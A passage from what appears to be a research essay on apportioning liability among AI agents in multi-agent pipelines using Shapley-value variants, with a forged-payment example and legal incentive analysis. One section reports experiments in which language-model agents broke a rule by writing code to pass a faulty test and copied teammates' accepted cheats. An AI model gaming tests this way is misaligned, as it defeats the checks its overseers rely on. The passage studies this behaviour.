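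Finally, the investigator can rerun the same agent, as Shah does. This keeps the system in its normal condition, but it cannot detect a mistake that the agent makes every time. Mahale therefore advises reporting how often rerunning the agent changes its action. If the action never changes, a result of zero doesn't show whether the agent contributed to the harm.

### One loss, five references

Take a shorter pipeline in which R passes an account number straight to E. R supplied a forged number, E sent the money without checking, and a loss of 1 was certain. Let $a$ be the chance that whatever stands in for R would also have supplied the forged number, and $b$ the chance that whatever stands in for E would also have sent the money. If these chances are independent, the probability of a loss is $ab$ with both stand-ins, $b$ if only R is real, $a$ if only E is real, and 1 if both are. The ordinary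 Shapley value is then

$$\phi_R=\tfrac12(1-a)(1+b),\qquad \phi_E=\tfrac12(1-b)(1+a).$$

R has the larger share when $b$ is greater than $a$, that is, when R's stand-in is less likely to fail than E's. The precedence Shapley value gives $b(1-a)$ to R and $1-b$ to E.

| What stands in for a missing agent | $a$ | $b$ | Ordinary: R, E | Precedence: R, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so no payment goes out | 0 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 1 |
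| A placeholder: last month's number for R, and for E a program that sends whatever it receives | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A competent substitute | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.22, 0.72 | 0.04, 0.90 |
| A second try by the same agent | 0.3 | 1 | 0.70, 0 | 0.70, 0 |
| A weak model that makes both mistakes | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The competent row is based on a convincing forgery, which a good retriever would accept six times in ten and a good executor would miss only once in ten. In the row for second tries, R sometimes finds the genuine email instead of the forgery, and E never checks names.

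E's maker is liable for most of the loss if the reference behaviour is that of competent substitutes, and for none of it if the same agents try again. The choice of reference behaviour also changes the total harm to be divided, from 1 to 0.94, 0.70 or 0. Efficiency guarantees only that the shares add up to this total.

### What replacement does to the case for restricted orders

One argument for counting only admissible orders was that E cannot execute an instruction that does not exist. This is correct under deletion, but deletion also distorts the losses measured for the coalitions that the precedence Shapley value does use. On a chain, every feasible coalition except the full one lacks the downstream agents, so if nothing replaces them, the work stops before any money moves. R alone then causes no loss, and neither do R and D together. The last agent therefore bears the whole loss, however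 the others behaved, as in the top row of the table.

Li and colleagues could use deletion because an agent with half of its written instructions can still attempt a task and earn a score, but half of a payment pipeline can't make a payment. To learn anything about R, an investigator therefore has to replace D and E with working agents. Anyone who can do that can usually find a substitute for R too, so this argument no longer excludes any order.

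But if nobody can replace an upstream agent such as R, perhaps because only R's maker has access to a certain database, coalitions without R cannot be run, and it is reasonable to leave them out. Otherwise, supporters of the precedence Shapley value have to rely on their other arguments, about evidence and about judging each agent on the work it received.

### Fault and existence

Replacing an agent with a reasonably careful one, instead of deleting it, measures the difference its faults made rather than the difference its existence made. This is much closer to what a court asks in a negligence case. If the forgery was so good that every competent retriever would have accepted it, $a$ is 1 and R's amount is zero under both rules. With deletion, the ordinary Shapley value still assigns half of the loss to R's maker, only because the payment needed a retriever. For a claim about a defective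 product, the natural reference is the same product without the defect.

The standard of care then has to be expressed as a number, and the parties will dispute it. Suppose E's maker persuades the court that competent executors miss 70 percent of such forgeries instead of 10 percent. E's ordinary Shapley value falls from 0.72 to 0.24, R's rises from 0.22 to 0.34, and R becomes the most responsible agent. The court could have an expert test the forgery on several executors already on sale. That would establish the usual miss rate, but most of the products on sale might be carelessly made.

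Sharma's simulated payment system contains something close to a standard of care. Sharma first restored every lost or late message, then compared the agent's loss with that of a reference, the best policy that used only information available at the time. The reference has to exclude hindsight, because any real agent looks negligent beside a substitute that knows the email is a forgery. In 6.9 percent of episodes the agent did better than the reference, in one case by $1,442.60, so the amount assigned to it was negative. The best policy is also a stricter standard than reasonable care, so a court that used it would hold firms liable for work that was careful but not excellent.

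Negligence claims often concern one particular precaution, such as telling E to check names. The right stand-in is then the same agent with better instructions. Lu and colleagues also tested this kind of change by having an optimiser rewrite each agent's prompt.

### Tests that swap or delete agents

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calculated Shapley values for four modules inside one agent, which handled planning, reasoning, action and reflection. A small open model, Llama3-8b-instruct, ran all four by default, and the model under test replaced it in each of the 16 possible combinations of modules. The dataset has over 1,500 tasks, including 110 in online shopping, 250 in route planning, 150 in booking flights and 250 in mathematics. Running every combination on every task therefore takes at least 24,000 attempts per model.

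The modules depend on one another, since planning feeds reasoning and reasoning guides action. Yang and colleagues could still count all orders because a default module replaced any that was missing. Modules with high values consistently improved results when combined, so the method is useful for choosing components. It would be less suitable for judging fault, because the default was chosen partly for its only moderate success rates, and a careless module can score well when compared with a weak one.

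Lu and colleagues ran the most direct test of how the reference changes the shares. They built teams of four or five GPT-5.4 agents and gave them 100 tasks from each of four benchmarks. Some teams also had an orchestrator, which assigns the work and writes the final answer. The payoff was the success rate, so these are shares of credit. When the reference was deletion, the orchestrator was the most important agent in every team that had one, and deleting it lowered success by a Shapley-weighted average of 16 to 34 percentage points. When the researchers instead ran the orchestrator on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, the effect ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 3.

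On a programming benchmark, only one agent could edit the team's solution. Deleting it lowered scores by 62 to 64 points in the teams without an orchestrator, but giving it better instructions raised them by only 2 to 3 points. A court that relied on deletion could conclude that this agent caused nearly every result, although its maker had little room to improve its instructions. *Agent That Matters* describes a similar pattern in MetaGPT, a team of agents that writes software. Its Product Manager agent was a "dominant veto player", while its quality assurance agent made a negligible or negative difference.

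The result also depends on which model replaces the agent. Lu and colleagues tried five open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, as stand-ins on a planning benchmark set in Minecraft. The agents' rankings varied with the stand-in, particularly near the bottom, and larger models were not reliably better stand-ins. The smallest model produced almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like deleting the agent.

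In a team of medical agents, replacing three agents with another model raised the team's ethical reasoning score by 4 points, while deleting three agents lowered it by 4.6. An arbiter who saw only the first result might blame agents that the second result suggests the team needed.

Lu and colleagues also compared four ways of averaging: removing one agent at a time, the ordinary Shapley value, the Myerson value, and the Owen value, which treats predefined groups of agents as units. They changed agents in the order each rule ranked them and recorded the average success rate. This rate typically differed by about 0.009 between rules, but ranged from 0.26 to 0.49 across references and team structures within a single benchmark. The reference and team structure therefore mattered far more than the rule for choosing which agents to change.

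The comparison did not include the precedence Shapley value. In three of the four team structures, agents send messages in both directions, so no order is admissible. In the fourth, the agents do not communicate, so the precedence and ordinary Shapley values are identical.

A language model can instead read the record and estimate how the team would have done without an agent, which takes fewer resources than rerunning the task. On the Minecraft tasks, these estimates disagreed with real reruns in 30 to 52 percent of cases, mostly by predicting success where the smaller team failed. More capable models were not consistently more accurate. In a claim for damages, overpredicting success would make the missing agents look less necessary than they were.

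### Repeating a run

After choosing a reference, the investigator has to rerun the agents, which rarely do exactly the same thing twice. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same answer to the same request. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 and the inputs to those tools scored 0.69. Fewer than 5 percent of the final messages matched. When requests were vague, the score for inputs was lower, at 0.52.

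Differences in the details did not predict failure in these tasks, since many were harmless, such as "alice" instead of "Alice". In a payment, however, the details include the account number, where a difference could cause harm. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also older than those in use at the end of 2026.

Yagubyan left the models' randomness at its usual setting. Setting it to zero would not make a hosted model give the same output every time. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware does the arithmetic (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026), so the same request can produce a different answer when the server is busier. Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab have removed this effect. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that they got identical output from a small model 1,000 times in a row, but that the server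 handled about 61.5 percent less work. Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed also gives identical output.

The harm function is an average over many runs, so measuring it doesn't require repeating the original run exactly. Exact repetition does help separate one step's effect from later chance events. Mahale redraws one step and reuses the original random draws for all the later ones. In a simulated chain of four steps, this gave an effect of exactly zero for the two steps with no influence. It also gave zero for the decisive step in about one run in ten, because that step's direct effect cancelled its effect through a later step. Reusing the draws requires a record of them, and it is harder when the changed step gives later agents different text to read.

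Measurement can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to chance. If a provider has retired the model version that E used, nobody can run E as it was. An investigator can substitute a newer version, but it may check names when the old one did not. Investigators can keep a copy of an open model indefinitely, which is a practical reason to use one as the reference.

When a tool acts on the world, the investigator has to simulate its effects. No one can send the €100,000 again to see whether the bank stops it, so the 18 percent chance that it does becomes an assumption in the simulation. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools throughout. Sharma could replay losses exactly because the agents were deterministic programs and the timing of every message could be held fixed.

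Someone also has to decide whether each rerun ended badly. For a payment, a simple rule can check whether the money reached the supplier. Medical advice may need a language model as judge. If the judge mislabels 5 percent of outcomes in each direction, a loss rate of $p$ appears as $0.05+0.9p$. Every marginal contribution then shrinks by a tenth, so the percentage shares stay the same. Uneven errors are worse because they can distort the shares. A judge that overlooks mistakes in well-written text, for example, will assign too little liability to agents that write well. Shah prefers fixed rules to judges for any result that people need to trust.

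### How many runs and at what cost

Suppose each rerun of the supplier payment ends in either a full loss or none, and an investigator wants to tell whether an agent's share is 30 or 40 percent. The total harm is 0.80, so the difference, $\delta$, is 0.08. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 20 percent risk of missing a real difference, the number of runs for each coalition is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\sum_S c_S^2\,p_S(1-p_S).$$

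Here $p_S$ is the loss rate when the agents in $S$ act as they did, and $c_S$ is the weight of that rate in the agent's share. For R's ordinary Shapley value, the weight is ±1/3 for four coalitions (none, R alone, D with E, and all three) and ±1/6 for the other four. The sum is 0.069, which gives about 85 runs per coalition, or 680 for all eight. Distinguishing 30 percent from 31 percent would take a hundred times as many.

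The precedence Shapley value needs only four coalitions, but each share is the difference between two rates, with no averaging to reduce the noise. For E the sum is 0.365, so the investigator needs about 450 runs per coalition, or 1,800 in all, which is more than twice the total for the ordinary Shapley value with its eight coalitions.

Neither figure would be expensive to run for three agents. One pass over all the coalitions in Lu and colleagues' deletion tests cost between $145 and $4,165 per benchmark, or roughly 1 to 45 cents per attempt at a task. At those prices, 680 runs would cost between $5 and about $310.

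But the number of coalitions doubles with every added agent, so for longer pipelines an investigator can sample random orders instead. If the total harm is 1, about 800 orders are enough to tell a 30 percent share from a 40 percent one, however many agents there are. With ten agents that means about 8,800 runs, since each order passes through 11 coalitions. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a simulation with 1,000 agents needed a million evaluations per attempt, and that the researchers had to give up on sampled Shapley values at that size.

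Restricting the orders makes them harder to count. In 1991 Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved that counting the admissible orders of a graph is #P-complete, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method is fast for every graph. Drawing admissible orders with equal probability is also difficult, so Li and colleagues used a sampler that favours some orders over others.

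Counting is rarely this hard in ordinary pipelines. Two parallel chains of five agents have 252 admissible orders out of 3,628,800, and these pass through only 36 feasible coalitions, counting the empty one. A computer can count the routes through 36 coalitions almost immediately, and the reruns would take far longer. Counting becomes a serious obstacle only in large graphs with many agents working in parallel.

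### Who would have to give access

To fill in the whole table for the supplier payment, an investigator would need help from at least four kinds of organisation:

- The company would have to supply its mail and supplier records as they stood on the day.
- The makers of R, D and E would have to provide their agents' instructions, settings and tools, or run the agents on request.
- The providers of the language models would have to keep the same versions available.
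- The bank would have to explain when it stops a transfer, so that the simulated bank behaves like the real one.

The makers have competing interests in the result, and a maker that reruns its own agent could choose favourable settings. An independent expert would have to run the agents or supervise the tests.

The precedence Shapley value requires much less. Competent substitutes can take over from the recorded output of R or D, so neither agent has to run again and their makers need only hand over logs. The ordinary Shapley value also depends on the harm of 0.40 from R and E together. To measure that, somebody has to run the real E on a flagged instruction that it never received.

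This practical advantage remains when substitutes replace the missing agents, but the permission value shares it without charging E for most of the loss.

Even the logs may not exist. The EU AI Act's right to an explanation of certain decisions has applied since 2 August 2026, but according to Mahale, the EU has postponed the duties to keep logs and technical documentation for many high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. A tool for paying suppliers may fall outside those duties. A court can order firms to disclose evidence in a product liability case, but handing over logs does not commit a firm to rerunning its agent on inputs chosen by someone else.

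## Whether the contributions of learned agents can be separated

Even if the investigator fills in the whole harm table for the supplier payment, someone might object that the Shapley value must fail for language-model agents. The objection is that it assumes the agents' contributions simply add up, while these agents react to one another.

The Shapley value does not assume that the agents' contributions can be separated. Its linearity axiom applies to adding up separate losses, not to adding up the contributions of separate agents. Its efficiency axiom makes the shares add up to the total however strongly the agents interact.

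Additive contributions are a much stronger condition. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (Stern and Tettenhorst, 2017) uses the standard term "inessential" for a game in which every coalition produces the sum of what its members would produce separately, so that $v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}v(\{i\})$. Each agent then adds the same amount regardless of which agents have already joined, and that amount is its Shapley value. The supplier payment is far from meeting this condition, because the three agents cause 0.20 separately and 0.80 together.

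| | Harm alone | Part of joint dividends | Ordinary Shapley value | Joint part of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.10 | 0.217 | 0.317 | 68% |
| D | 0.05 | 0.167 | 0.217 | 77% |
| E | 0.05 | 0.217 | 0.267 | 81% |

The mistake is to read 0.317 as harm that R did by itself. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) gives an agent's marginal contribution as a sum of dividends,

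$$v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)=\sum_{S\subseteq C}\Delta_v(S\cup\{i\}).$$

R therefore adds between 0.10 and 0.55, depending on who has already joined, and never exactly 0.317.

A share near zero can mislead too. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) trained a model to use the light level and the hour to predict whether an office was occupied. In one case, the light reading raised the predicted probability by 16 percentage points when the hour was unknown and lowered it by 24 points when the hour was known. The average is −4 points, so light looks unimportant even though it changed the prediction substantially either way. An agent that prevents harm when paired with a careful checker and causes it when paired with a careless one could have a share near zero for the same reason.

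There is some evidence that contributions can be separated. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of a single agent: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On a question-answering benchmark with a small Llama model, a formula that added a fixed amount for each component explained 91.6 percent of the variation in scores. It also predicted the scores of left-out combinations better than a formula that included terms for pairs of components.

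But a good additive fit doesn't show that shares are separable. The best additive fit to the supplier-payment table explains 86 percent of the variation, although three quarters of the harm is joint. It predicts a harm of 0.64 instead of 0.80 when all three agents act as they did, and −0.15 when none do. Much of Liu's fit also comes from one component, tool use, since scores averaged 0.204 with tools and 0.043 without. Component contributions also varied across models. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.212 with the small model and raised it from 0.369 to 0.441 with a larger one.

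### Agents that change one another's behaviour

Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026) provides the most direct evidence about separate agents. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault.

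When agents worked alone, 7 percent broke the rule. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94 percent broke it after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. The problems themselves could explain part of that gap, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its teammates to cheat too. A later experiment avoided this confound by changing only the number of accepted cheats in the record.

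| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | Cheated with one in view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The harm an agent does therefore depends on both its model and its input, so no single number describes its contribution in every team.

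Later agents can also repair an error or make it worse. Qi and colleagues describe how one invented fact or misrouted message can set off a series of failures that hides where the trouble began. In Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents when the record had no labels. When the record labeled the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20 percent after the same warning without the label.

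Even a good checker did not fully contain the problem. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Honest work could also do harm, since 14 percent of agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated, while none did with an empty record. If the reference behaviour were doing nothing, those honest teammates would be assigned a positive share of the harm.

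Agents built on the same model may also fail together without influencing one another. In the first round of Vaid's team experiment, when the record was still empty, 133 of 408 agents cheated. All of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid traced the cheating to a sentence in their instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions omitted it. The experiment did not compare single-model teams with mixed ones, so it doesn't show how much mixing models would help.

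A hypothetical example shows how shared weaknesses affect the shares. Suppose a name checker (C) and a fraud checker (F) each miss one forgery in ten, and the money is lost only if both miss it. The loss occurs in 1 of 100 cases if their mistakes are independent, but in 10 of 100 if they run on the same model and miss exactly the same forgeries. Suppose also that the reference behaviour is that of an equally accurate checker built on another model, with independent mistakes. Replacing either checker then brings the risk from 10 in 100 back to 1 in 100, so the harm is zero for C or F alone and 0.09 for both together.

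The ordinary Shapley value holds each maker liable for 0.045, although neither checker is worse than its substitute and the harm comes entirely from pairing them. The company that chose the pair and the firm that supplied the model to both makers are not players in this game.

### The first cheat and the copies

We can build a harm function from Vaid's figures for GPT-4.1. Suppose a first agent cheats and the record shows its work as accepted. Ten other agents then work in parallel, and each sees only that one cheat. Each cheat counts as a harm of 1, and an honest agent replaces any agent outside the coalition. Each of the ten causes an expected harm of 0.09 if the first agent is honest and 0.86 if it cheats.

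| Rule | First agent | Each of the ten others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedence Shapley value | 1.00 | 0.86 | 9.60 |
| Ordinary Shapley value | 4.85 | 0.475 | 9.60 |
| Effects join first | 8.70 | 0.09 | 9.60 |

Under the precedence Shapley value, the first agent's maker pays for only one cheat, however many agents copy it. This is defensible because every agent had been told not to cheat, and Claude Opus 5.5 shows that refusing was possible. But 0.77 of the expected harm from each copy required both the first agent's example and an agent willing to follow it. The precedence Shapley value assigns all of this harm to the copier's maker, while the ordinary Shapley value splits it equally between the two makers.

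Neither calculation includes the program that accepted the first cheat. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record included one more line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The firm that ran the acceptance check should therefore be counted as a player, as should whoever wrote the sentence about acceptance.

The dependency graph can also omit influence that an agent carries from one task to the next. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 percent cheated on the second, against 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. A graph of the second task alone would contain no arrow from the original cheater. The effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39 against 32 percent).

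Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the previous work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

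Outside an experiment, it is harder to tell whether one agent influenced another or the other already tended to act that way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which bad behaviour seems to have spread among agents through a message board. The agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so an arbiter who blamed the first post for everything its readers did later would probably overstate its effect.

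### Loops and repeated turns

Neighbours in Vaid's networks influenced one another. Ordinary pipelines can have loops too. If D asks R to confirm an account number and R replies, each depends on the other, so no order of joining is admissible.

One solution is to unroll the conversation into steps, such as R₁ → D₁ → R₂ → D₂ → E. Each step then counts as a player, the graph has no cycle, and each maker pays the total for its agent's steps. But the result then depends on how often each agent acts. Suppose a loss of 1 occurs only if three steps by R and one by E all go wrong. R's maker pays 3/4 under the ordinary Shapley value over steps, but each maker pays 1/2 if the players are whole agents. Under the precedence Shapley value over steps, the maker whose agent acted last pays the whole loss, so liability for a long exchange could depend on which agent took the final step.

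The Semantic Shapley Value of Jiang and colleagues avoids the first problem by merging all of an agent's steps before dividing the credit. This does not help the precedence Shapley value, because merging the steps brings the cycle back.

Unrolling is also difficult because the steps of one run may not exist in another. A competent drafter might have asked R nothing, and then R₂ would never have happened. Jiang and colleagues point out that every rerun can change the later context and trigger different responses. An investigator can deal with this by treating each whole agent as one player, so that either the real agent or its substitute takes all of that agent's turns. The ordinary Shapley value then works with loops of any length.

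Routers raise a similar problem. A router is a program or agent that decides during the run which agent acts next. Suppose a router sends ordinary payments straight to E and flagged payments to a fraud checker first. R's forged number carried no flag, so the fraud checker never appears in the log, but it would have acted if a competent drafter had raised the alarm. The harm function can include this by averaging over the possible routes:

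$$v(S)=\sum_g p_S(g)\,h_g(S)-h_0.$$

Here $p_S(g)$ is the probability of route $g$ when the agents in $S$ act as they did, $h_g(S)$ is the expected harm on that route, and $h_0$ is the expected harm when every agent is a substitute. The admissible orders are harder to define because each route has its own graph. Stern and Tettenhorst mention a class of games in which one player must precede another in some coalitions but not in others, which is closer to this case. An arbiter who used only the route actually taken would let the router's choice determine the other makers' shares.

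### Penalties instead of forbidden orders

Lee and colleagues designed the Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value, published in May 2026, for graphs with cycles. It gives each pair of players a weight $\omega_{ij}\ge 0$ for how strongly $i$ should come before $j$. If the players are otherwise equal in priority, an order $\pi$ has probability

$$p(\pi)\propto\exp\Bigl(-\beta\sum_{i\ne j}\omega_{ij}\,\mathbf 1[j\text{ comes before }i\text{ in }\pi]\Bigr).$$

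The sum is the total weight of the arrows that the order violates, and $\beta$ sets how heavily violations count.

Suppose D sends E two drafts and E sends one back, so an arbiter sets $\omega_{DE}=2$ and $\omega_{ED}=1$. The order D, E has a penalty of 1 and the order E, D has a penalty of 2, so D joins first with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$. If a loss of 1 occurs only when both fail, the agent that joins last is charged for it.

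| $\beta$ | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Very large | 0 | 1 |

If R, D and E instead formed a full circle with equal weights, a very large $\beta$ would leave three orders that each violate only one arrow: R, D, E; D, E, R; and E, R, D. With the original harm table, the shares would be 0.333 for R, 0.217 for D and 0.250 for E. These are close to the ordinary Shapley values because no agent in a circle is first or last.

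Lee and colleagues tested the method on 20 language models whose answers another model merged into one. The order weights came from human votes, which contain cycles, on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. GPT-4's value was 1.26 with no priorities and 6.85 with $\beta=32$. It fell to 1.05 when the researchers also gave open-source models a strong priority to join early. They conclude that an evaluator should report a range of values and explain the priorities behind them. The models answered in parallel, so the test doesn't show whether the method gives sensible shares when agents return work to one another. A court would also need to choose one value of $\beta$, which it cannot determine from the harm data.

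### Reporting joint harm separately

Another response to interaction is to stop forcing joint harm into individual shares. A Shapley interaction index measures how much a group's members change one another's effects. For two agents $i$ and $j$ joining a coalition $T$, the interaction is

$$v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T).$$

According to *Faith-Shap* (2022), a positive interaction means that two agents add more together than separately when $T$ is present. For R and E, the interaction is 0.25 without D and 0.30 with D. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0.275. The index is 0.175 for each of the other pairs.

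These numbers are useful for diagnosis but cannot be used to divide liability. *TT-FSI* (2026) notes that the index lacks efficiency for groups of more than one player. In the supplier payment, the individual Shapley values and the three pair terms add up to 1.425, because the pair terms count joint harm that the individual shares already include.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) solves this by keeping the two apart. If the report stops at pairs, each agent gets only the harm it does alone. Each pair $S$ gets its own dividend and an equal part of the dividends of larger groups that contain it:

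$$I(S)=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{\Delta_v(T)}{\binom{|T|}{2}}.$$

The three-agent dividend of 0.05 contains three pairs, so each receives 0.017 of it.

| Term | Amount |
|---|---|
| R alone | 0.100 |
| D alone | 0.050 |
| E alone | 0.050 |
| R and D | 0.167 |
| R and E | 0.267 |
| D and E | 0.167 |
| Total | 0.80 |

For ten agents, a report of individual and pairwise terms has 55 terms, compared with 1,023 dividends. The terms can be negative. When either agent in a pair would have caused the harm alone, the pair's negative term corrects for counting the same loss twice.

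### Measuring how far a game is from additive

Kumar and colleagues propose a different remedy, the Shapley residual, which keeps the shares unchanged and measures what they omit. It builds on Stern and Tettenhorst's geometric account of the Shapley value. In this account, coalitions are the corners of a cube, and each edge connects a coalition to the one formed when one more agent joins. For agent $i$, the list $\nabla_i v$ contains its marginal contribution on each edge where it joins and zero on every other edge.

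If $i$'s contribution is the same in every coalition, some harm function $v_i$ has changes along the edges that match the list exactly. Otherwise, one finds the closest match by least squares, and the difference is the residual $r_i$:

$$\nabla_i v=\nabla v_i+r_i.$$

Stern and Tettenhorst prove that $v_i(N)$ is the agent's ordinary Shapley value. The residual is therefore the part of the agent's behaviour that its share cannot represent.

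Two agents, R and E, cause a loss of 1 only if both fail. R adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second. The $v_R$ whose changes are closest to R's list of contributions is ¼ for R alone, −¼ for E alone and ½ for both. Its changes differ from the list by ¼ on each of the four edges, so the residual's length is $\sqrt{4\times(1/4)^2}=½$. Dividing by the list's length, which is 1, gives a scaled residual of 0.5.

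In the supplier payment, the scaled residuals are 0.33 for R, 0.36 for D and 0.37 for E. Each would be zero if the contributions were additive, and 0.65 if the loss required all three failures.

Groups of agents also have residuals, which can show which contributions can be separated. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, translated to agents, R always adds 1, while D and E add nothing separately but 2 together. Each of the three has a Shapley value of 1. D and E each have a positive residual, but the pair's residual is zero because neither interacts with R. An arbiter could confidently separate R's harm from the pair's, but not D's from E's.

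Restricting the orders in which agents join can hide the interactions between them. On a chain, only one admissible route leads from no agents to all of them, so some $v_i$ always matches the list exactly and every residual is zero. In a similar example from Stern and Tettenhorst, one player has a left glove, two others have a right glove each, and a pair is worth 1. If the owner of the left glove refuses to join first, that player gets the whole value, and the game looks additive although nobody can make a pair alone. An arbiter who uses the precedence Shapley value should therefore calculate the residuals from the full harm table, which requires the same invented runs that the rule was supposed to avoid.

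Residuals also take more computation as the number of players grows. Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 30 players for ordinary prediction models, and having to rerun language-model agents would lower it considerably.

### What to do with a share that belongs to no single agent

A court could charge each firm separately for the harm its agent did alone and apply joint and several liability only to the joint terms. Suppose R's maker is bankrupt and the court is dividing the expected loss of €80,000. If every firm owed only its ordinary Shapley share, the company would recover about €48,300. If the court instead applied joint and several liability to the joint terms, D's maker would have to cover the R-and-D term and E's maker the R-and-E term. The company would recover €70,000 and lose only the €10,000 that R caused alone. D's maker would pay €30,000 and E's maker €40,000,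 if they split the D-and-E term equally.

This fits the legal distinction between divisible and indivisible harm better than a Shapley share does. It is harsher on solvent firms than separate shares, but milder than making each one liable for the full €80,000. The court would still need a rule for contributions among the solvent firms, and it would have to credit negative terms to the defendants so that the victim did not recover the same loss twice.

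Sometimes it is better to charge the joint part to whoever combined the agents. In the example of the two checkers on one model, each maker supplied a product as good as its rivals', and only the company knew that it was using both. This argument is weaker when a firm's agent broke a clear rule, as the copiers did in Vaid's experiments.

An insurer faces the same problem before any loss occurs. R adds between 0.10 and 0.55 to the expected harm, depending on how D and E behave, so an insurer can't price a policy for R's maker accurately without knowing the rest of the pipeline. It could sell the maker one policy for harm that R causes alone and another for joint harm, with a higher premium on the second if several checkers use the same model. A large residual would be a sign that the insurer needs to test the whole combination.

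Credit shares measured in a small team may not hold in a larger one. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* proves that, when the outcome measure is nonlinear, no single scaling factor can convert shares from a small sample into full-scale shares. In data from the social network Bluesky, the most-followed 1 percent of accounts received 11.3 percent of the credit for one topic's popularity in samples of 100 highly visible users, but 3.7 percent among all 1.67 million users. An insurer that tested four agents would therefore need new tests before covering a network of 256.

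## Whether the sharing rule gives firms good incentives

If firms know in advance how an arbiter will divide a loss, the rule can also affect how much they test, how many agents they sell and where those agents sit in the pipeline. A division that seems fair after a loss may give firms only a weak incentive to prevent the next one.

### Care before the loss

Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, give an example with two firms that can pollute a river. Pollution from either firm alone kills 70 fish, and pollution from both kills 100. Each fish is worth 1, and prevention costs each firm 49. Both firms should prevent the pollution, because prevention costs 98 in total and saves fish worth 100.

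Under a but-for test, each polluter owes only for the 30 fish that would have survived if it alone had been careful. A firm that expects the other to pollute would rather pay 30 than spend 49 on prevention, so both may pollute. Under the ordinary Shapley value, each polluter owes 50, the average of 70 and 30, which is just enough to make prevention worthwhile.

Firms take the right amount of care under any sharing rule in which careful firms owe nothing and careless firms together cover all the extra harm. No firm will spend more on care and damages together than due care would cost, because it could take due care and owe nothing. Since total damages equal the extra harm, adding up this limit over all firms shows that the total cost to society cannot exceed its level when everyone is careful.

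This argument supports the precedence Shapley value as well as the ordinary one. If the reference behaviour is due care, a careful agent adds no harm in any order, and both rules divide the whole loss. In the river example, the precedence Shapley value would charge a careless upstream firm 70 whatever the downstream firm did, so the upstream firm would be careful. The downstream firm, expecting this, would also face a charge of 70 if it were careless. Charging the whole loss to one careless firm also gives firms good incentives, provided the arbiter never names a careful firm by mistake. The Myerson and permission values can charge faultless agents, so the proof does not cover them.

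The two Shapley values differ when some firms will be careless regardless of the sharing rule. Suppose only one maker in the supplier payment example is willing to improve its agent to the competent standard.

| Maker that improves its agent | Expected loss avoided | Ordinary Shapley charge avoided | Precedence Shapley charge avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| R's | €55,000 | €31,700 | €10,000 |
| D's | €40,000 | €21,700 | €20,000 |
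| E's | €50,000 | €26,700 | €50,000 |

Under the precedence Shapley value, R's maker would refuse to pay €20,000 for a test that prevents a €55,000 loss. Refusing would be sensible if D and E were competent, because the test would then prevent a loss of only €10,000. The rule makes R's maker plan as if the later agents will do their jobs, but it gives E's maker exactly the right incentive.

Lando and Schweizer assume that the parties act simultaneously. This assumption may fit firms that test their agents without knowing who else will join the pipeline, even though the agents later act in sequence. They note that the result extends to sequential choices if the later party's standard of care does not depend on what the earlier party did. In a pipeline, the standard might depend on the earlier party's actions, since a warning from R could require E to check more carefully.

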